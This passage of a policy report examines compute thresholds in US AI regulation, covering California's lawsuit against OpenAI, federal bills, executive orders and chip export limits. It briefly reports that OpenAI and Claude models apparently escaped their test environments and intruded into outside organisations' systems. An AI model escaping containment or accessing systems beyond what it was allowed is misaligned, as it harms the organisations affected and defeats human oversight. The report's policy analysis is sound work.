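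The state wants money and court orders changing how OpenAI works. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far higher.

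OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct such behaviour and would keep working with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

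Pusateri is right that other companies have the same problem. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations. This is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, but it does raise a difficulty with relying on lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena had warned that, while reporting is voluntary, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company that watches OpenAI go to court may disclose less about its own failures unless the law requires it to.

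### The proposed changes

By the time of the suit, OpenAI had asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would directly address what happened at Hugging Face, but because it would apply only to "frontier models", it would still depend on the compute threshold.

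Newsom's September order asked for recommendations by 16 November. He published them on 18 November, and they include much of what he vetoed in 2024. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development, state safety standards, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and law.

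Several proposals would restore provisions that lawmakers cut from SB 53 in 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts would extend protection to contractors who raise concerns, as well as employees, and require companies to report more kinds of incidents. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. SB 1047's limit was 72 hours. The state might also assign auditors to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

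CalMatters' list includes a requirement that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state would receive the figure itself, not just notice that a company had passed a fixed threshold. Officials could use it to learn things about a company's progress that they can't learn from one model's training total, such as whether AI systems are doing a growing share of its research. The list does not include a change to the 10^26 threshold or a power for an agency to revise it.

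If the legislature adopts the wider definition of an incident but keeps the 10^26 threshold, compute will decide more cases than it does now. A developer would have to report a loss of control like the one in July only if its model was above the threshold. The heavier duties would also make mistakes about coverage more serious. A rich developer whose best model took 8 × 10^25 operations is now exempt from some publishing and reporting duties. If the new rules used the same threshold, it would also be exempt from independent testing and from having to show that it can shut its models down.

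Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the Department of Technology's recommendations on the threshold are due less than four weeks later. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bill they pass. An ordinary bill passed during 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately.

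## US federal thresholds from the 2023 order to the 2026 bills

The states took the figure of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. The threshold determined which companies had to report, and the order did not restrict what they could train or release.

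The Commerce Department could raise or lower the threshold without an act of Congress. The order required the department to define which models companies had to report and to update that definition regularly. The figures in the order applied only until the department issued its first definition. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that kept the threshold at 10^26 operations, but it had not finished the rule when the order ended four months later.

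### The lower threshold for biological models

The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. It did not explain the number, but there are two likely reasons. First, a protein model can lead its field with far less compute than a general language model, because it trains only on proteins, while most of a general model's training goes to grammar, programming and everything else people write about. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed every biological model that existed in 2023. Second, the possible harm, such as help with designing a more dangerous virus, is severe enough to justify covering a larger number of harmless models.

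Few models were anywhere near 10^23. The figures in this table come from developers' reports or from the usual rule of thumb.

| Model | Developer | Year | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Google DeepMind | 2021 | 3 × 10^21 | 0.03 |
| ESM-2 | Meta | 2022 | 7 × 10^22 | 0.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
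| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

When Biden signed the order, xTrimoPGLM was the only one of these models above the threshold, but it was Chinese, so the US reporting duty did not cover it. ESM3, from an American start-up, passed the threshold the following year. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a Nobel Prize, used about 3 per cent of the threshold amount of compute.

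Compute is as rough a proxy for risk in biology as elsewhere. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make the model less useful for designing them. That exclusion probably reduced the danger more than a large cut in compute would have, but it would not have taken the model below the threshold.

The word "mainly" also allowed a company to avoid the biological threshold by adding other data. Training a model with 10^24 operations on data that was 60 per cent biological, for example, would have used ten times the biological threshold. If the company added ordinary text until the biological share fell to 45 per cent, training would take about 1.3 × 10^24 operations and the general threshold would apply instead. The model would have learned from the same amount of biological data, but its training would have used little more than a hundredth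 of the general threshold.

Even so, the order partly addressed the objection Newsom later made to California's first bill, that small specialised models may be as dangerous as large general ones. A second threshold made the rule more complicated but let it cover some small specialised models without covering thousands of harmless general ones.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended with it because no statute contained the thresholds. They had rested on the president's authority over the executive branch, which made them easy both to revise and to abolish. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that outside estimates put well above 10^26 operations. None of the federal proposals that followed has a separate threshold for biological models.

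### Proposals that start from 10^26

In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to submit these systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Those who did not take part would face heavy daily fines. Because release would depend on going through the programme, crossing the threshold would burden a developer more than it did under Biden's order.

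The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Like an ordinary law, a joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature. California's Department of Technology is in roughly the same position, since it can propose changes but not make them.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model must be general in its output, so the bill doesn't cover models that only design proteins.

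The bill divides frontier developers into three tiers by size, measured over the previous three years and including affiliated companies:

- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new frontier model.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
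- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, puts about five companies in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, applied a revenue test even to basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The LessWrong essayist had complained that a laboratory with ample investment but no sales could train frontier models and have no duties. The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue test only for the lowest tier. Both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $6 billion without selling anything would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit.

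A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice to developers. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold so that it covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, and to account for more efficient algorithms. But more efficient algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do under the bill. If dangerous models began to appear at 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

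This restriction is defensible because it would keep an agency from extending its own powers to firms that Congress never meant to regulate, and a company below 10^26 could rely on the FRONTIER Act not to reach it without a new law. But the restriction makes sense mainly if the likelier mistake is covering too many companies, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models has made that assumption much weaker.

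The restriction would matter more because the bill would also limit the states. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, and the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The federal law would probably prevent California from applying its disclosure rules to models above 10^25 operations.

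The FRONTIER Act is also broader than the state laws because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion if at least one of the models involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

### A threshold in dollars

The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute by its cost. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the day the FRONTIER Act went to committee. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as ensuring that developers of the most powerful systems can slow them down, suspend them or shut them off.

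The House text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop the AI system must cost more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. The company must also offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeys an emergency order.

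The amount of compute that a dollar threshold allows changes with prices. At the chip price of $2 an hour assumed earlier for California's vetoed bill, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and at $1 it would buy twice as many. As computing became cheaper, the threshold would exempt larger models, while better algorithms would make models of any given size more capable. The bill refers to compute used to develop a system, which might include experiments and failed runs as well as final training. Counting these would make the test stricter but harder for an outsider to check.

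The revenue test applies regardless of who trained the model, so a software company that built a service on someone else's model could fall under the bill if the service earned $500 million a year. A model that its developer used only internally would be exempt, because the developer would not be offering it to anyone. The more capable of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so the bill might not have covered it.

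The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment and every year after. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, whether a company's activities could advance AI capabilities that matter to national security, and what the technology can do. This is the broadest power to revise in any of the bills. The Secretary could adjust for falling prices, lower the threshold after a disclosure like Anthropic's, or apparently replace compute with something else. Companies would have less certainty, since the definition they planned around could change before they finished a long development project.

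### A classified threshold

Trump replaced Biden's approach with one that does not use compute. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then consults other officials and decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

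This threshold measures danger more directly than a FLOP count does, because it depends on how well a model can hack rather than on its size. But it is narrow, and a model that gives excellent advice on biological weapons could still fall below it. Unlike with a compute threshold, a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be covered. The director can also move the threshold without a public procedure.

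Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the agency applies it consistently. She also notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

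The government seems to have gone beyond a voluntary scheme. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. If officials are blocking releases, a company that crosses the threshold can lose weeks of sales, and it may not know in advance where the threshold is.

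### Anthropic's combined test

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would apply to a developer only if it met a compute test and a size test. Its models must take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. As a formula:

covered = (compute > 10^25) and (AI revenue > $500 million or AI research spending > $1 billion)

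Because of the "or", a company with no sales can still be large enough to fall under the law, unlike in the higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act. But size alone is not enough, since the "and" adds a further requirement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and base a law's coverage on the developer, as US law often does in finance and insurance. They argue that what an AI system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A trigger based on the model's own characteristics can therefore go out of date quickly, and they doubt that an agency could easily keep updating one. Anthropic's test reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a company that spent $10 billion a year on research would be exempt if it trained all its models with less than 10^25 FLOP.

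Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests adding a capability threshold later. It also wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year. The framework does not specify whether the agency could change the numbers itself or only recommend a change.

By October, Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and was showing it to members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" on X but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, published a reply to critics, which thezvi reproduced.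 He said the draft put the framework into legislative language and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the amounts of harm it specified. He did not list the 10^25 threshold among the main points of criticism.

| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | Who could change the test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if mainly biological | Commerce Department, up or down |
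| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Systems above 10^26 operations | Congress, after a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Models that reach a secret level of hacking ability | Director of the NSA |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Systems with more than $100 million of compute, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Secretary of Homeland Security, every year |
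| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | Models above 10^25 operations, from developers with large AI revenue or research spending | Not settled, though an agency would review the test every year |

### Whether 10^25 would burden small developers

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, so the law would reach developers whose models are far less capable. Small firms and independent developers would then have to pay for safeguards meant for the most advanced systems. He argued that large companies could absorb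 these costs more easily, giving them an advantage over smaller rivals.

Sacks had made a broader version of this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

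Anthropic argues for the lower figure because a 10^26 threshold misses powerful models. Sam McCandlish supported this argument on 4 December, when he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less compute than that. His statement also suggests that Sacks's 10^27 is too high to describe leading models in general.

Anthropic's proposal already included the size test when Sacks spoke. The company's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes applying the rules "only" to models above 10^25 from companies that meet the revenue or spending test. The law firm Baker Botts takes the size test from the June framework in its summary of the draft, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and Anthropic says the draft represents the framework's proposals. The framework's wording is therefore the best public guide to whom the bill would cover, although Anthropic is still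 revising the draft.

Four hypothetical developers show how much difference the size test makes: a start-up, a very large company that trains strong models with unusually little compute, a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, and a medium-sized software company with one unremarkable model.

| Developer | AI revenue a year | AI research spending a year | Largest model (FLOP) | 10^25 alone | 10^26 alone | Anthropic's combined test |
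|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | $80 million | 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Efficient giant | $20 billion | $15 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Laboratory without sales | None | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software company | $700 million | $200 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

Sacks's argument about small firms fails against the test Anthropic proposed, which exempts the start-up in the table and would exempt almost any independent developer. The argument would hold against a law that used 10^25 operations alone. At the same chip price of $2 an hour, that much computing costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. If the duties cost $5 million a year, the start-up would spend a quarter of its revenue on them, and the giant only 0.025 per cent.

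His argument about competition applies more strongly to medium-sized firms. The software company's model is far behind the frontier, but the company would still have to test it for catastrophic risks, pay an outside evaluator and publish a risk report every six months. If this also cost $5 million, it would take about 0.7 per cent of the company's AI revenue, nearly 30 times the giant's share. The company could probably afford it, but the public would gain little from it. A second, simpler examination that cleared unremarkable models early would remove most of this cost, but the framework does not include one.

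Anthropic's criticism of the 10^26 threshold holds for the efficient giant, which has $20 billion in revenue but whose models the FRONTIER Act would not cover either. Whether the criticism holds for Anthropic itself is less clear. If the company's strongest models took more than 10^26 FLOP, as one outside observer guessed, it would already be a frontier developer under that bill. It would have to publish a safety framework and undergo audits, and the threshold would exempt only its smaller models. That exemption would still matter if those models were dangerous, but the government would at least oversee the company that made them.

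The giant falls under the combined test because Anthropic lowered the compute figure. Adding a size test with "and" can only exempt developers, and some of those exempted could be dangerous. If the start-up raised more money and trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $167 million, it would have basic duties under both the FRONTIER Act and California's law. It would have none under Anthropic's test, because it would still earn less than $500 million and spend less than $1 billion on research. As chips become cheaper, more firms will be able to train such models without becoming large. Anthropic could close this gap by also covering any developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its size, with lighter duties for smaller ones.

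The AI Kill Switch Act would probably cover none of the four at first. The start-up's and the software company's models cost too little to train, and the laboratory has no revenue. The giant's largest model would cost about $83 million, so the bill would cover the giant only if the cost of experiments counted towards the $100 million threshold or Homeland Security changed the definition.

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026, and those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors who reintroduce them can decide whether to keep the 10^26 threshold.

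## Performance limits on exported AI chips

Congress has not yet passed a compute threshold for AI developers, but the Commerce Department has enforced one for AI chips since October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence for export to China, based mainly on their performance. The limits apply to a chip's speed, not to the total number of operations used to train a model. At first they were closer to a ban than a filter, because the bureau presumed that it would refuse most licences.

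The bureau can change the limits without a vote in Congress, and often does so without consulting the public first. Chipmakers have openly redesigned their products to fit the limits and have told shareholders how each change affected sales.

### The limits of October 2022

The limits first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design weapons (including nuclear ones) and monitor its citizens. China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, which made it hard to tell which exports would end up in weapons programmes, so the bureau used a chip's performance as a proxy for how it would be used.

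A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing performance of 4,800, on a scale explained below, and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second with chips other than its working memory. The transfer rate matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly share results, and a fast chip with a slow link spends more of its time waiting for data.

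The bureau later named its measure of processing performance "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Including it lets the bureau compare chips that use different number formats. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the bureau uses the highest figure. It ignores any extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros.

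Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the limit. Its link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. The bureau evidently chose limits that would just cover the A100, then the standard chip for training large models.

### The A800 and H800

In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same TPP as the A100, but Nvidia had cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so the A800 could be exported without one. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had done the same with its newer H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800. The Chinese version, the H800, still had more than three times the TPP limit, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

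This is bunching, and it is far easier to see than bunching among AI models would be, because Nvidia published the A800's specifications and said the chip met the government's test.

The slower link made training less efficient. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, reported assigning 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication, although any large cluster would need some capacity for this. The company still trained a model close to the frontier with chips it could lawfully buy.

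### The revision of October 2023

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, so the A800 and H800 could no longer be lawfully sold without one. The bureau explained that some chips outside the original limits had proved nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

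A limit on TPP alone would have left a workaround. Suppose a company used the H100's technology to make a chip a quarter of the size. Its TPP would be about 3,950, below the limit, but four of them would match an H100. To prevent this, the bureau also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. The quarter-sized chip would have the same density, far above the limit of 5.92.

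| Type of chip | Performance | What an exporter to China needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | A licence, which the bureau presumed it would refuse |
| Data-centre | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | To notify the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
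| Other, such as gaming | TPP of at least 4,800 | To notify the bureau, which had 25 days to object |
| Other, such as gaming | TPP below 4,800 | Nothing under this rule |

Treating gaming chips separately kept the controls from covering many chips they were not aimed at. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a graphics card for home computers, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8. Without the exemption, it would have needed the same licence as an H100. The bureau also confirmed that its controls did not cover routers, or appliances such as DNA sequencers, just because they contained a fast chip.

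The exemption only partly covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, which has a TPP of about 5,300. Exporters could still send it to China after notifying the bureau. But in another case of bunching, Nvidia released a slower version for Chinese buyers in December 2023, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The performance density limit caught some ordinary commercial chips. Nvidia sells the L4 for jobs such as processing video and running small AI models in data centres. It is slow and has no special link to other chips, but it is also small, so its performance density is 6.6 and it needed a licence, which the 2022 limits would not have required. The exemption for gaming chips, by contrast, can let through chips that buyers then put in data centres, because it depends partly on how a company markets a chip. However, gaming cards' small memories and slow links make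 them a poor choice for training large models.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the revised limit of 2,400 at which an exporter might have to notify the bureau. Its density is 2.9, just below the other revised limit of 3.2. This table uses Nvidia's published figures and the areas of the chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Density | Licence needed under 2022 limits | Licence needed under 2023 limits |
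|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | 19 | No | Yes |
| L4 | 1,900 | 64 | 300 | 6.6 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, which neither version of the rule limited. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions, because a language model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes, so an H20 can read it at most 57 times a second and an H100 at most 48. For a single user, the H20 could therefore answer slightly faster than the H100, even though only the H100 needed a licence.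 When a chip serves many users together, processing performance matters more and the H100 is faster.

The bureau knew by December 2024 that memory was important, when it restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024). But the H20, which contains that kind of memory, stayed on sale. Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported that by early 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's models.

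In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, she would control the new chip the very next day. Sixteen months later, on 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two (Nvidia, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

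The US government told Nvidia that its H20 chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, very likely breaching a separate limit on supplying chips for supercomputers.

Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. It had designed the chip for China alone. It later sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, although an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live had doubted that anyone elsewhere would want such a weak chip.

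In July 2025 the government reversed its decision and told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20. It issued the first in August. Officials expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling Chinese developers one of Nvidia's weaker chips would keep them dependent on American technology.

### The rules of 2026

The government went much further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips still need a licence, but the bureau now considers each application on its merits. They include Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing performance and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900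 is just under the limit. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier.

An exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. For each chip model, exports to China cannot exceed half the number the exporter has sold for use in the United States. That cap could still allow very large exports. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could apply to export 500,000 to China. Running together at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. The bureau put the rule into effect on the day it was published, without asking for comments.

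None of these limits clearly prevented Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of advanced chips and appeared free to rent computing time on them to Chinese customers. The bureau had once advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules.

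In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

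The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it starts renting them to such customers. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

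Because this limit applies to the combined performance of many chips, a customer cannot avoid it by renting more, weaker chips. Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take a little over four months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 and about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore allows serious work but not training at the frontier.

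Companies may also stay just below this limit. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate. A Chinese company might then rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centres. It could serve its users that way, but training one large model across them would be difficult. Asking a foreign firm with more chips to do the training would not avoid the licence requirement. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when a data centre uses this much computing power to train models for Chinese companies.

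The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or videos people see. This spares a large and mostly harmless use, but the same chips can train a language model, so the bureau has to trust data centres to know what their customers are doing. Other ordinary businesses face new burdens, because chips bound for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries now need licences unless the customer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have US approval.

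The rule may also be open to challenge in court. The bureau previously supported a bill giving it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips to data centres that would rent them to Chinese companies, which surprised many of those involved.

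### What the limits changed

The limits made large training runs in China slower and more expensive. A run of 10^25 operations that would take Meta's H100s 18 days would take the same number of H20s about 119 days. A buyer could match the H100s' speed by using nearly seven times as many H20s. Even if an H20 cost half as much as an H100, the chips would cost more than three times as much in total, before counting electricity and buildings.

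Nvidia's sales figures suggest that the 2023 revision mattered much more than the original rule. Before the revision, China and the other affected countries still provided 20 to 25 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue. In the following quarter China's share fell to around 5 per cent. Nvidia later regained some of this business with the H20, which brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025. The limits presumably explain part of the US lead in compute, though American companies also have more money to spend.

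It is much harder to say whether the limits held back the Chinese military, which was their stated purpose. Critics who commented on the 2022 rule argued that Chinese weapons mostly rely on older chips that China can make itself. The bureau accepted that this was true of some weapons, but replied that China needed advanced chips to design others, such as hypersonic missiles. Public evidence does not settle the matter. The limits also apply whether the buyer is a weapons laboratory or an online shop, so many of the sales they prevented would probably have been harmless.

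Other critics said the rules were so complicated that small companies would break them by accident or give up lawful trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed but replaced its calculation of processing performance with a clearer one. In the same document, it told one commenter that it had kept the test of link speed. The new text leaves that test out, and the law firm Baker McKenzie confirms that the bureau removed it.

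The bureau also rejected requests for more time to adjust, because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. The same objection applies to the bureau's own slow revisions, which gave Chinese companies almost a year to buy A800s and H800s, and more than a year to buy H20s. Restricting future sales could not recover the chips already in Chinese data centres.

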